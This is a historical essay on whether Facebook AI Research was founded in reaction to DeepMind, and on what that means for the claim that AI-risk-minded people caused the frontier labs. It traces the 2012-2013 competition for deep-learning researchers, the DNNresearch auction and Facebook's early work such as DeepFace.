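# Whether Facebook AI Research was founded in reaction to DeepMind

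## The argument from FAIR and the objection to it

Facebook AI Research, or FAIR, is the artificial-intelligence laboratory that Facebook announced on 9 December 2013. Its first director was Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers to find useful features in raw data. Facebook is now Meta, and the initials stand for Fundamental AI Research. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta combined FAIR with the group that built its chatbots in January 2024. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* reports that Meta later put the lab inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, formerly of the data company Scale AI. LeCun has left the company.

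DeepMind is three years older than FAIR. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who had become a neuroscientist, founded it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, an AI researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Google bought the company in January 2014, after Facebook had also tried to buy it, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, the deep-learning team Google had started in 2011. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reported that Hassabis ran the merged company until 5 August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, leaving the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge. Kavukcuoglu's new title is senior vice president (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026),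 and Hassabis is also chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

The origins of the two labs matter to a dispute about responsibility, because several of the companies now building the most powerful AI began among people who feared it. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help to run the forum LessWrong, wrote that their own circles (people working on AI alignment, effective altruists and the rationality community) had a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They suspected a large effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive, but were quite uncertain whether the world would be better without the three labs. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes the passage and treats the influence as an achievement. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*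 (2024) instead accuses those who warn of extinction of having done their best to speed AI up.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that every one of the early AI labs began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. FAIR looks like an exception. Without an exception, it would be hard to tell whether leading labs need such people or merely happened to attract them.

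### The argument in steps

Neither the argument from FAIR nor the objection to it has a standard published form, so the versions here are reconstructions and can't be attributed to any particular writer. Both use the phrase "AI-risk-influenced founders", which means founders who decided to start a lab, or got early funding, partly because of people worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

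1. FAIR became a frontier lab, that is, an organisation able to build AI systems at or near the best of their time.
2. The people who founded and paid for FAIR did not act out of worry about catastrophic AI, and the scientist they chose to run it rejects that worry.
3. So at least one frontier lab arose without AI-risk-influenced founders.
4. The motives that moved Facebook, such as better products and the fear of falling behind competitors, also move other large technology companies.
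5. So frontier labs would have appeared even if nobody worried about AI risk had ever started or funded one.

The claim that FAIR reached the frontier has decent support. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, wrote that FAIR regularly advanced the state of the art, and relayed Facebook's own list of the lab's contributions. The list included PyTorch, free software for building neural networks that became popular well beyond Facebook, and RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook used to find hate speech and bullying. How close FAIR came to the frontier in any given year is still debatable.

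The claim about motives rests on more than LeCun's opinions. He is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival, but his most famous remarks about it came years after 2013, and he did not decide alone that Facebook should have a lab. Mark Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, recruited him. Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product and was at first reluctant to create the lab. He still judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, though he was more patient with it than with a product team. He was recalling this six years later, but he described only commercial considerations and no concern about AI's dangers.

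### The objection

Someone can accept all of those facts and still reject the conclusion. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and soon afterwards announced a lab of its own. If it built FAIR because DeepMind existed, and DeepMind existed partly because of people who feared AI, then those people indirectly contributed to FAIR's founding, even if FAIR's founders had no contact with them. In that case FAIR can't show what would have happened without them, just as a patient in the control arm of a drug trial who borrows pills from a friend in the treated arm can't show what happens without the drug.

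The objector claims that FAIR depended on DeepMind and that DeepMind depended on the people worried about AI. Philosophers call this kind of dependence counterfactual, meaning that one thing would not have happened, or not in the same way, without the other.

When one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first does not always depend on the third. In a stock example from philosophy, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen. Something similar could be true here. Without help from the worriers, Hassabis might have taken a job at Google and built much the same team there, and Facebook would then have faced an even stronger Google.

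Even where the chain does hold, uncertainty about each link multiplies. To use invented numbers, suppose that without the worriers there is a 60 percent chance of no DeepMind, and that without DeepMind there is a 30 percent chance that Facebook never builds a lab like FAIR. Suppose also that Facebook would have built FAIR in any world with DeepMind. Then the chance that removing the worriers removes FAIR is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. An objector who finds each link fairly plausible may therefore still have only a modest objection.

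### DeepMind's debt to people who feared AI

The link is mainly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who became the best-known advocate of the view that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. He co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ego, fear and money* that all three of DeepMind's founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, which made him its first major investor.

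Accounts differ on how Hassabis met Thiel. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco and spotted a chessboard. Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the two men met at the Singularity conference, where Hassabis talked to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight and was invited to the house for the next day. According to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Legg brought Hassabis to the conference and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

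These versions fit together fairly well. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the institute founded the conference in 2006 with Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The 2010 programme lists a talk by Hassabis on a new approach to AGI, a talk by Legg on measuring intelligence, and a panel with Legg and Yudkowsky. So whoever made the introduction, DeepMind's founders and its first big investor were involved in a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to create.

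Hassabis was determined enough that he could perhaps have reached Thiel by another route. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing to meet him. DeepMind would have found it harder to replace Thiel as an investor. Mallaby said there was "no plan B" because nobody else was willing to back an AI startup whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. That is a biographer's judgement about investors who were never put to the test, but Hassabis's earlier attempts to raise money in London make it believable. One self-described venture capitalist there took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

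Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear, though. A LessWrong *Book review* of the biography says he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would put in no more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Elon Musk's investment was more clearly motivated by worry. About two years after DeepMind's founding, Musk told Hassabis about his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that it would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow. Musk had not considered this, Metz and colleagues wrote, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology.

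The same reporters described the three founders as convinced that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The three probably differed in this. Legg was the closest to Yudkowsky's circle, and Millicosm's reviewer calls him Hassabis's link to it. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's book as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared its assumption that the best hope for safe AI was a "singleton", by which he meant a single elite team that would work in seclusion and bring superintelligence into the world with care.

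On this evidence, DeepMind easily meets the definition of a lab with AI-risk-influenced founders, which requires only that the founders owed something to people worried about AI risk. Whether DeepMind's founding depended on that worry is less clear. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens, and his first company, the games studio Elixir, was an attempt to put early AI into games. He wanted to build AI well before Thiel was involved, and seemingly before Yudkowsky was.

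### Wanting AGI and fearing it

Two facts about DeepMind are easy to confuse: its founders wanted to build AGI when few people were interested in AI of any kind, and they had ties to people who thought AGI might be a disaster. The ambition is more striking, so it is the natural explanation for why DeepMind was unusual and why a rival might have reacted to it, but it does not support the objection on its own. Suppose that Facebook did react to DeepMind, and that Hassabis would have built the same lab even if nobody had ever worried about AI. Facebook would then have had the same lab to react to without that worry, and the argument from FAIR would be unaffected.

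FAIR's history shows that people can have the ambition to build human-like intelligence without fearing it. Kahn reported that LeCun set up the lab with the explicit goal of creating such intelligence. LeCun nevertheless dismisses the fear. Jerome Pesenti, who later headed both research and applied AI at Facebook, did not accept the goal under its usual name. He said, "I don't believe in AGI," and objected to thinking of human intelligence as one general-purpose system. Larry Page of Google also had the ambition without the fear. In a 2015 argument with Musk, he said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against the digital life of the future.

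Speaking at the Singularity Summit doesn't prove that someone was afraid of AGI either. Kurzweil, who co-founded the summit, is a great enthusiast for superhuman machines, and the 2010 programme on MIRI's page also covered a regenerating mouse and whether scientific consensus exists. Hassabis's talk there is good evidence that he wanted AGI and knew people who worried about it, but poor evidence that he was worried himself.

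The two motives are awkwardly connected, because warnings about superintelligence also advertise it, and someone who hears one may decide to build the machine. When Hassabis told Musk that an AI could follow him to Mars, Musk's reaction, in Mallaby's retelling, was that he wanted to do AI too. A founder could therefore owe a great deal to the people who worried about AI while sharing little of their worry. To test the objection, it is more useful to ask what would not have happened without the worried people than what any one founder privately felt.

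### What about FAIR could depend on DeepMind

"Facebook built FAIR because of DeepMind" can mean at least four things, and they do very different damage to the argument.

The strongest version of the claim is that Facebook would never have set up a lab of this kind without DeepMind. If that is right, and if DeepMind in turn depended on people worried about AI, then FAIR is not an example of a lab that arose without them.

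A milder claim is that Facebook would have founded the lab anyway, but later. A delay of six months would barely weaken the argument. A delay of ten years would support much of what Habryka and Pace suspected, since they were concerned about how soon advanced AI arrives as well as who builds it.

Size here includes money, researchers and offices. Without DeepMind, Facebook might have hired a dozen people for FAIR instead of the many more it did hire. A lab that small might never have reached the frontier, in which case FAIR would still have existed but would no longer support the first step of the argument.

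The lab's form includes who led it, how far it stood from the product teams, how freely it published, and what it was trying to build. It is easy to imagine Facebook creating a different sort of lab. In September 2013, before it announced FAIR, Facebook had formed a small in-house deep-learning team called the Facebook AI Group. That team could have grown into a large engineering department with no professor at its head and no stated interest in human-like intelligence. Schroepfer called the decision to create FAIR "a big change for the company", referring to a change in form, the move to research with no immediate product attached.

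Commentators in December 2013 had explanations other than DeepMind for why Facebook wanted an AI lab. Meghan Neal, in a news report the day after the announcement, called Facebook late to a race that Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and some startups had already joined. A commentary in The Conversation described the lab as Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of DNNresearch, the tiny company of the Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. If that purchase or the wider race would have been enough to make Facebook act, then FAIR's existence was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient alone. Facebook would then have built a lab without DeepMind, though DeepMind could still have hastened it, enlarged it or changed its character.

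## The competition for deep-learning researchers, 2011 to early 2013

DeepMind was a small startup in a field where much larger companies had begun to spend money. Between 2011 and early 2013, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu competed for a handful of deep-learning researchers, and Google publicly demonstrated what such researchers could do. This competition is the main alternative to DeepMind as an explanation for FAIR's founding.

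### How Google Brain began

Google's team started as a side project. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who consulted for Google, had helped set up Project Marvin there, named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. X, Google's secretive lab for experimental projects, funded it. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) reports that Ng ran into Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, in early 2011 and told him about the project. Dean gave it the fifth of his time that Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. The two brought in Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience, and then Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, as the first intern. Google's engineers soon called the project Google Brain.

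In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrew Ng* episode, Ng said he started Google Brain because of a graph by Adam Coates, a member of his Stanford group. Coates had trained learning algorithms of different sizes and plotted their accuracy. The bigger ones did better, and accuracy was still rising at the largest size Stanford's few processors could handle. Google had data centres, so Ng and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun pitched the project there. Friends in the field told Ng that merely making networks bigger was a bad career move.

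Dean had believed something similar for twenty years. His 1990 undergraduate thesis was about training neural networks on many processors at once. He thought then that 64 processors would be enough for interesting problems, but he recalled in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that the field had needed about a million times more computing power. Computers began to reach that level around 2008. Dean told the podcast Latent Space that he started on neural networks at Google in late 2011, but the team's best-known paper dates from December 2011, so Lewis-Kraus's earlier date is more likely.

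From the start, the team wanted to get machine learning out of the laboratory and into everyday products much faster, according to *Brain*, a page on X's own site. Some people at Google also had larger ambitions. *The man behind the Google Brain* (Siegel, 2013) linked Ng's work to a theory that human intelligence stems from a single algorithm. As early as 2000, ten years before DeepMind existed, Larry Page had said that the ideal search engine would have to understand both the question and the documents, and that this was clearly AI.

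The accounts by Ng, Dean and Lewis-Kraus give no sign that fear of AI had any part in starting or funding Google Brain, though they could easily have left out an old friendship or a conference talk. Neither Ng nor Dean mentioned anyone worried about catastrophic AI when explaining why they took up the work. Lewis-Kraus, who interviewed the team, wrote that his story was not about people who think technology is bound to create an apocalypse. Google paid for the project, and Page, its chief executive, did not share the worry. The nearest link is Kurzweil, the Singularity Summit's co-founder, who was working at Google by the spring of 2013, but Google Brain was two years old by then.

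### The YouTube result

The team became famous for an experiment on pictures from YouTube. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a neural network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which pictures contained one. They used a single unlabeled frame from each of 10 million videos. The network had to pass each image through its layers and rebuild it from the output, with a penalty for using too many artificial neurons at once. A network can do this with fewer active neurons if some of them respond to things that appear often in the pictures. The network had a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

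The researchers then tested the neurons on 37,000 other images, about a third of them faces. The best neuron distinguished faces from everything else with 81.7 percent accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 percent, so this was a real but moderate success. When the researchers removed the pictures with faces from the training set and retrained the network, the best score fell to 72.5 percent, about the same as a simple filter's. The network had evidently learned about faces by seeing them. It had also formed a neuron for cat faces, which was the one that made the news.

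Le and colleagues then used what the network had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection labeled by what the photographs show. The network put 15.8 percent of the test photographs into the right one of 22,000 categories. They reported a 70 percent relative improvement, which puts the previous best at about 9 percent. Random guessing gets less than 0.005 percent.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor who had kept working on neural networks through decades of neglect, influenced the decision to work without labels. Around 2005 he sketched an argument for Ng on a napkin. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds. If each connection stores one bit, the person has to learn 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁵ bits every second. No parent can name things that fast, so most learning must happen without labels. Ng told Fridman that he still thought this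 kind of learning was important, but that the team had put too much effort into it too early. He thought they had been right about scale.

The paper was available from December 2011 but reached the public in June 2012, when the team presented it at a conference in Edinburgh. History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers Appears to Emulate Activity* quotes the New York Times article of 25 June, "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000". In *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, on the blog Educating Silicon, a Google employee called the paper really important and remarked that the team had achieved its result just by using more computation. Dean and Ng's (2012) *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, posted on Google's blog the day after the Times article, probably mattered more to a competitor. They wrote that they were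 already working on larger networks and were applying the approach to speech and language with other groups in the company.

### The 2012 image-recognition contest

Hinton spent part of 2012 at Google Brain. He wanted to come for only three months, so for contractual reasons Google had to hire the 64-year-old professor as an intern. A few months later he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some of them as close as spider monkeys and howler monkeys. A program gets five guesses at each photograph and makes an error if none of them is right. The Toronto network had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. (Google's 15.8 percent in the YouTube paper looks similar, but it was a rate of correct answers on a much harder task.)

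Entries in this contest usually differed by fractions of a percentage point. The Toronto network won by almost 11 points, making about 40 percent fewer mistakes than the next best program. Krizhevsky presented the result to a standing-room-only audience in Florence that October.

Krizhevsky trained the winning network in about six days at his parents' house, on one computer with two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Any company could afford that equipment, although a rival could reasonably have concluded from the cat experiment that deep learning required data centres like Google's. Hiring somebody who knew how to do the work was harder because, by Lewis-Kraus's estimate, only a few dozen academics were working on neural networks in 2011. Software that recognised what was in photographs also had obvious uses for a company such as Facebook, whose users posted enormous numbers of them.

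### The DNNresearch auction

Baidu was the first company to pursue Hinton and his two students. Yu Kai, an AI researcher who had recently joined Baidu, had met Hinton at a conference and took particular notice of the Toronto results. Metz and colleagues reported that Baidu offered the three $12 million to work in Beijing. Hinton turned the offer down, but it made him curious. "We did not know how much we were worth," he said. After talking to lawyers and acquisition experts, he decided that the three of them would auction themselves. The company they formed for the purpose, DNNresearch, had no products, so a buyer would be paying for three people and their ideas.

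Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part in the bidding. DeepMind dropped out quickly as the price rose. The other three took the bidding to $20 million and then to $25 million. Microsoft dropped out when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million, and then dropped out again. Google and Baidu continued to $42 million and then $43 million. Hinton and his students stopped the auction at $44 million, although the bids were still climbing, because they wanted to work for Google.

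Metz and colleagues had documents from the auction as well as interviews, so the sequence is probably reliable. Hackford (2021), in *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI*, gives the same final price, but she was writing up a talk by Metz, so hers is not an independent source. In Lewis-Kraus's shorter version, Google approached the three after the contest and they accepted. Hinton told him he had assumed Google wanted their intellectual property. "Turns out they were interested in us," he said. Google paid almost $15 million per person, and the total was more than three and a half times Baidu's first offer for all three.

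DeepMind was the only bidder whose founders are known to have been influenced by concerns about AI risk, and it had very little effect on the outcome. The price in this kind of auction depends on the last bidders left, which were Google and Baidu. Without DeepMind, Hinton would almost certainly still have gone to Google for about the same price.

Hinton is now among the best-known people warning about AI, but this doesn't show that DNNresearch was connected to AI-risk circles, because he became known for those warnings in 2023, when he left Google. In their account of the 2012 auction, Metz and colleagues mention the money and his preference for Google, but no concern about catastrophe.

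### What Microsoft and Baidu were building

Microsoft's best-known work was on speech. In 2011 its researchers presented results showing that deep learning could be used to build systems that understand spoken language, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald reprinted in June 2012. "This is the hottest thing in the speech recognition field these days," LeCun said in the same report, a year and a half before Facebook announced that he would run its lab. In October 2012 Microsoft's head of research, Rick Rashid, gave a talk in Tianjin, China, while software transcribed his English and translated it into spoken Chinese.

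Less is on record about what Baidu had built by then. It had hired Yu and stayed in the auction past $42 million, and in January 2013 it announced an Institute of Deep Learning. In November 2013, Boston University's *Large Scale Neuronal Network Simulations Take Off* listed Baidu with Google, IBM, Microsoft and NEC among the companies using deep learning in their newest speech and image systems. Some of that work was presumably under way in the spring. Baidu later hired Ng away from the American side of the competition, and by the end of 2016 he led 1,300 people there.

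The record contains almost nothing about ties between Microsoft or Baidu and AI-risk circles. Metz and colleagues traced such ties for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic but reported none for Microsoft's or Baidu's work in these years, though neither company was their main subject. Yu's views about AI risk do not come up. The simplest reading is that both companies saw a better way to handle speech and images and paid for it out of their own revenue.

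### Why Hassabis began to think of selling

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Independence was much harder to sustain after the auction, because DeepMind needed the same sort of people Google had just hired. Google had paid nearly twenty times as much for three of them as Thiel and his firm had first invested in DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis decided he had no choice but to sell.

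Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites Mallaby's biography for the view that Hassabis knew, when he sold DeepMind, that the race would go to whoever could afford to keep operating. This view partly reflects hindsight, since by 2026 every AI company was short of cash except those with a rich parent company. But it fits Thiel's refusal, by late 2012, to invest more.

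So some of the influence ran opposite to the direction the objection assumes. DeepMind came up for sale partly because Google, Microsoft and Baidu had made researchers so expensive, and this gave Facebook its chance to bid. Facebook and Google were both trying to buthe London company by the end of 2012, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Facebook had not bid for DNNresearch, but at about the same time it was ready to consider buying an AI company. It is hard to tell from the dates whether DeepMind or the competition for researchers prompted its interest.

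### The view from Facebook in spring 2013

Even if DeepMind had never existed, someone at Facebook who followed the field could have read the YouTube paper and Google's plans for speech and language. The contest results and Microsoft's work on speech were also public. In late 2012, X had moved the Brain team into Google proper as a group ready to work on products. History of Information dates Google's hiring of Hinton and acquisition of his company to March 2013. By that spring, MIT Technology Review was explaining to general readers how one layer of a network learns edges and the next learns corners.

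The bidding was private, and detailed accounts of it came out years later. Facebook may have heard the price through gossip, but it did not need to know the price to see that Google wanted deep-learning researchers. Google had bought a three-person company with no products right after those three people won a contest by a huge margin.

Lewis-Kraus wrote in December 2016 that Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu had set off an arms race for AI talent over the previous four years, which dates its start to about the time of the auction. There is no record of Apple or Amazon bidding for DeepMind, which suggests that a large technology company could join the race without having lost such a bid. But he was writing after all six had joined, so his list doesn't show how soon Facebook would have joined otherwise.

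Google Brain had fewer than ten people when it left X, and much of its work went into Google's own products, so a company that wanted to catch up could have copied it with a small team of engineers rather than a lab like FAIR. A company that wanted a scientist of Hinton's standing to lead the effort had few candidates. One was LeCun, who had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto and was the lead author of an influential 1998 paper on convolutional networks, the type of network that had just won the contest. In the spring of 2013 he was still a professor at New York University.

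## Facebook's own deep-learning work before the lab, 2012 to October 2013

Facebook had used machine learning for years, mainly in its personalised news feed, before it hired anybody known for deep learning. Zuckerberg had no early reason to favour neural networks. Andrew Bosworth, who taught him AI and later worked at Facebook, recalled in Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* that people at the time thought neural networks were a dead end. He had taught the subject as a once-great technology that had reached its limits.

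### Ranking posts and recognising faces

In August 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking Facebook's News Feed, explained the process to reporters. According to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, a typical user had about 1,500 possible stories a day. Facebook's software predicted how much each one would interest the user, partly from their reactions to earlier posts, and put about 300 in the feed. Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review report of 20 September 2013, puts the number at 30 to 60, perhaps counting only the stories the software judged most important. In *Facebook tunes ranking of stories in news feeds* (2013), Backstrom compared the scale of the problem to that of search at Google and Bing, but said Facebook needed different techniques because its results were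 personal.

Facebook's conventional methods required experts to choose by hand which features of the data the software should examine. Elliot Turner, whose company AlchemyAPI rented out deep-learning software, told MIT Technology Review that a new technique for understanding images or language typically improved results by a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was bringing improvements of 30 percent or more in vision and speech. Turner had a commercial interest in deep learning, but the Toronto team had won the 2012 image contest by at least that much.

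Facebook had also spent heavily on recognising faces. On 18 June 2012 the Israeli company Face.com confirmed that Facebook had bought it. CNNMoney's *Facebook acquires facial recognition startup Face.com* (2012) noted that Facebook was already using Face.com's software, as were thousands of other developers. Globes' *Facebook acquires Face.com for $100m* (2012) put the price at $100 million, which was more than twice what Google would pay for DNNresearch six months later. Face.com's co-founder and technology chief, Yaniv Taigman, later led Facebook's best-known early work in deep learning.

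The purchase came a week before the New York Times article about Google's cat detector and about half a year before the earliest reported interest in DeepMind. So Facebook's interest in software that could analyze photographs began well before DeepMind could have influenced it. It is not clear that Facebook wanted deep learning yet, because the leading face-recognition systems of the period still relied on features that engineers had designed by hand.

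### The leadership review of 2013

Popular Science's 2015 article *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* traces Facebook's AI research to a 2013 review by its leaders. Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and others looked back over almost ten years of the company's history and asked what it would need to thrive for the next 10 or 20. Some engineers had been experimenting with convolutional networks, which LeCun had pioneered. The technology impressed Zuckerberg even at that early stage, and he hired first Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a researcher at Google Brain, and then LeCun.

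This would explain, even without pressure from a rival, why a company that had avoided research with no direct tie to a product changed its mind. Research that may take ten years to benefit the company makes sense to managers who are planning for the next twenty years rather than just the next one.

The account doesn't say in which month the review took place, though, and it probably came from people at Facebook, who by 2015 had a successful lab and good reason to remember its founding as foresight. A review of the next twenty years would also naturally have covered competitors. If it took place early in 2013, it came just after Google bought Hinton's company, and Facebook could easily have discussed long-term plans and rivalry with Google together.

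### The Facebook AI Group

The Facebook AI Group had eight people and had only recently started work when MIT Technology Review described it in September 2013. Facebook kept the group's experiments secret, but Schroepfer and Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager who was helping assemble the group, would talk about its purposes.

Schroepfer mentioned the news feed first and called it Facebook's "killer app". People had more friends than before, so there was more to sort through, and they now looked at the feed on their phones in spare moments, such as waiting in a coffee shop. "We have five minutes to really delight you," he said. He thought deep learning could also help people organise their photos or pick the best one to share. The reporter added that deep learning might improve ad targeting.

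Almost three months before Facebook announced LeCun's appointment, Narayanan said that the group would work on Facebook's products and also on more general research, which Facebook would make public. Open publication later became an important part of FAIR. LeCun told Popular Science that a lab had to be very open about its research to attract the best people, and that this fitted Facebook's existing philosophy of openness. Narayanan's promise supports LeCun's account. DeepMind is an unlikely model for this openness, given Hassabis's idea of an elite team working in seclusion.

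The eight-person group was similar in size to Google Brain, which had fewer than ten people when it left X. But with so few people, and the news feed as its most obvious task, it was still far from a research laboratory. By 2015 FAIR had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. LeCun, who knew about the earlier group because a former student of his had joined it, told The Daily Beast in December that a research lab was "not something that Facebook has done so far". Facebook also seems to have had little in-house expertise at first. LeCun said in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science that the company originally called him and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer in Montreal, for advice on how to get into the field.

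### Hiring from Google Brain

The former student was Ranzato, who moved from Google Brain to Facebook that September. He had taken his doctorate under LeCun in New York, then spent two years with Hinton in Toronto. He worked at Google from October 2011 to September 2013, according to his CV (Ranzato, 2026). He knew firsthand how Facebook's main competitor did deep learning, because he was the second author of the paper on YouTube images and had worked on DistBelief, Google's system for training one large network across many machines.

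At New York University, Ranzato had also written papers with LeCun and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who later joined DeepMind. He could have told Facebook something about the company, but in a field of a few dozen academics, almost any experienced recruit would have known somebody there. His two years at Google Brain gave him a much stronger link to Google, which suggests that Facebook was looking to Google.

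LeCun later said that Ranzato's quick results persuaded Zuckerberg to create a research lab. If he was right, FAIR owed a good deal to skills that Ranzato had learned in New York, in Toronto and at Google Brain. Those skills did not depend on DeepMind or, as far as anyone has reported, on people worried about catastrophic AI.

### DeepFace

The group's most famous result was a system for telling whether two photographs show the same person. *DeepFace* (Taigman et al., 2014) described how it worked. Taigman and Ranzato wrote the paper with Ming Yang of Facebook and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University.

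People rarely look straight at the camera in ordinary snapshots, so the system first straightened the face. It located six points around the eyes, nose and mouth and used them to scale, rotate and crop the picture. It then located 67 more points, fitted them to a generic three-dimensional model of a face, and redrew the picture as if the person were facing forwards. This put the eyes in roughly the same place in every picture, so the neural network could learn one set of patterns for the area around the eyes and another for the area around the mouth.

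The network had nine layers and more than 120 million adjustable parameters. The researchers trained it for three days on 4.4 million Facebook photos of 4,030 people to name the person in each one. The network could not name people outside that group, so to compare new faces, the researchers used the output of the layer just before the guess as a numerical description of each face and measured how similar two descriptions were.

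They tested DeepFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs arranged in 6,000 pairs. DeepFace correctly identified whether both photographs showed the same person in 97.35 percent of the pairs. People scored 97.53 percent on the same faces, cropped so that little else was visible, and the best earlier system scored 96.33 percent. DeepFace's best score came from combining several networks, but a single network scored 97 percent.

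Deep learning was responsible for only part of this. Without the straightening, accuracy fell to 87.9 percent. With straightening but older, hand-designed features in place of the network, it was 91.4 percent. The number of photographs also mattered. Training the network on only a tenth of the Facebook photos more than doubled its error rate at naming people, from 8.7 to 20.7 percent. The best earlier system had learned from about 100,000 images, and Facebook had 44 times as many.

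Facebook had a strong reason of its own to take up deep learning, because it had so many labeled faces that it could get more out of the method than almost anyone else. By 2015 it was using DeepFace to tag photos automatically.

DeepFace became public in March 2014, three months after Facebook announced FAIR. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted then that it was still a research project. But in an earlier version of the paper, which reported a slightly lower score of 97.25 percent, Taigman and colleagues gave their affiliation as the Facebook AI Group. That links the project to the team that existed before FAIR, although some of the work may have continued after LeCun's arrival.

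Another project can be dated more firmly. *PANDA* (Zhang, Paluri and colleagues, 2013), first posted in November 2013, presented a system that judges from a photograph whether a person has long hair, wears glasses, and so on. Four of the five researchers, including Zhang, Paluri and Ranzato, had Facebook affiliations. Zhang was also at the University of California, Berkeley, as was the fifth, Trevor Darrell. The system combined the results of 150 small networks, each trained on image patches showing a certain part of the body in a certain pose, with those of a network that processed the whole person. On a standard test it scored 79 percent in mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks the right photographs above the wrong ones. The best earlier method scored 70.7 percent, and an ordinary deep network trained on the same Facebook photos scored 58 percent.

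PANDA appeared within three months of Ranzato's arrival. Facebook's engineers had probably started the work before he came, since three months is a short time to collect and label photographs of almost 25,000 people, design a new method and write it up. This fits the Popular Science account, in which engineers were already trying convolutional networks when Ranzato, Zhang's co-author, joined them. The paper also shows that Facebook was publishing research before it had announced a research lab.

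### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg described the group to investors on 30 October 2013, less than six weeks before he announced FAIR. In Facebook's *Q3 FY2013 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), he set out three long-term goals: to connect everyone, to understand the world and to build what he called the knowledge economy. He placed AI under the second goal. He said Facebook had formed the group to do "world-class artificial intelligence research" with everything people had shared on the site, and that this would help make sense of the material so that Facebook could answer people's questions. He also said Facebook had started to assemble some of the best people in the field.

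He had just been talking about Graph Search, Facebook's new search tool. The company had begun testing searches of all the posts people had ever written, about 1.2 trillion. Employees who had worked on web search engines told him that the collection was larger than any web search index. To answer a question from that many casual posts, software would need to understand ordinary language far better than existing systems did.

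This was both a product and a competitive reason for the AI Group. Answering questions was Google's business, and Google was already applying deep learning to language. Zuckerberg did not name Google as a rival in these remarks, but the service he described would compete with it.

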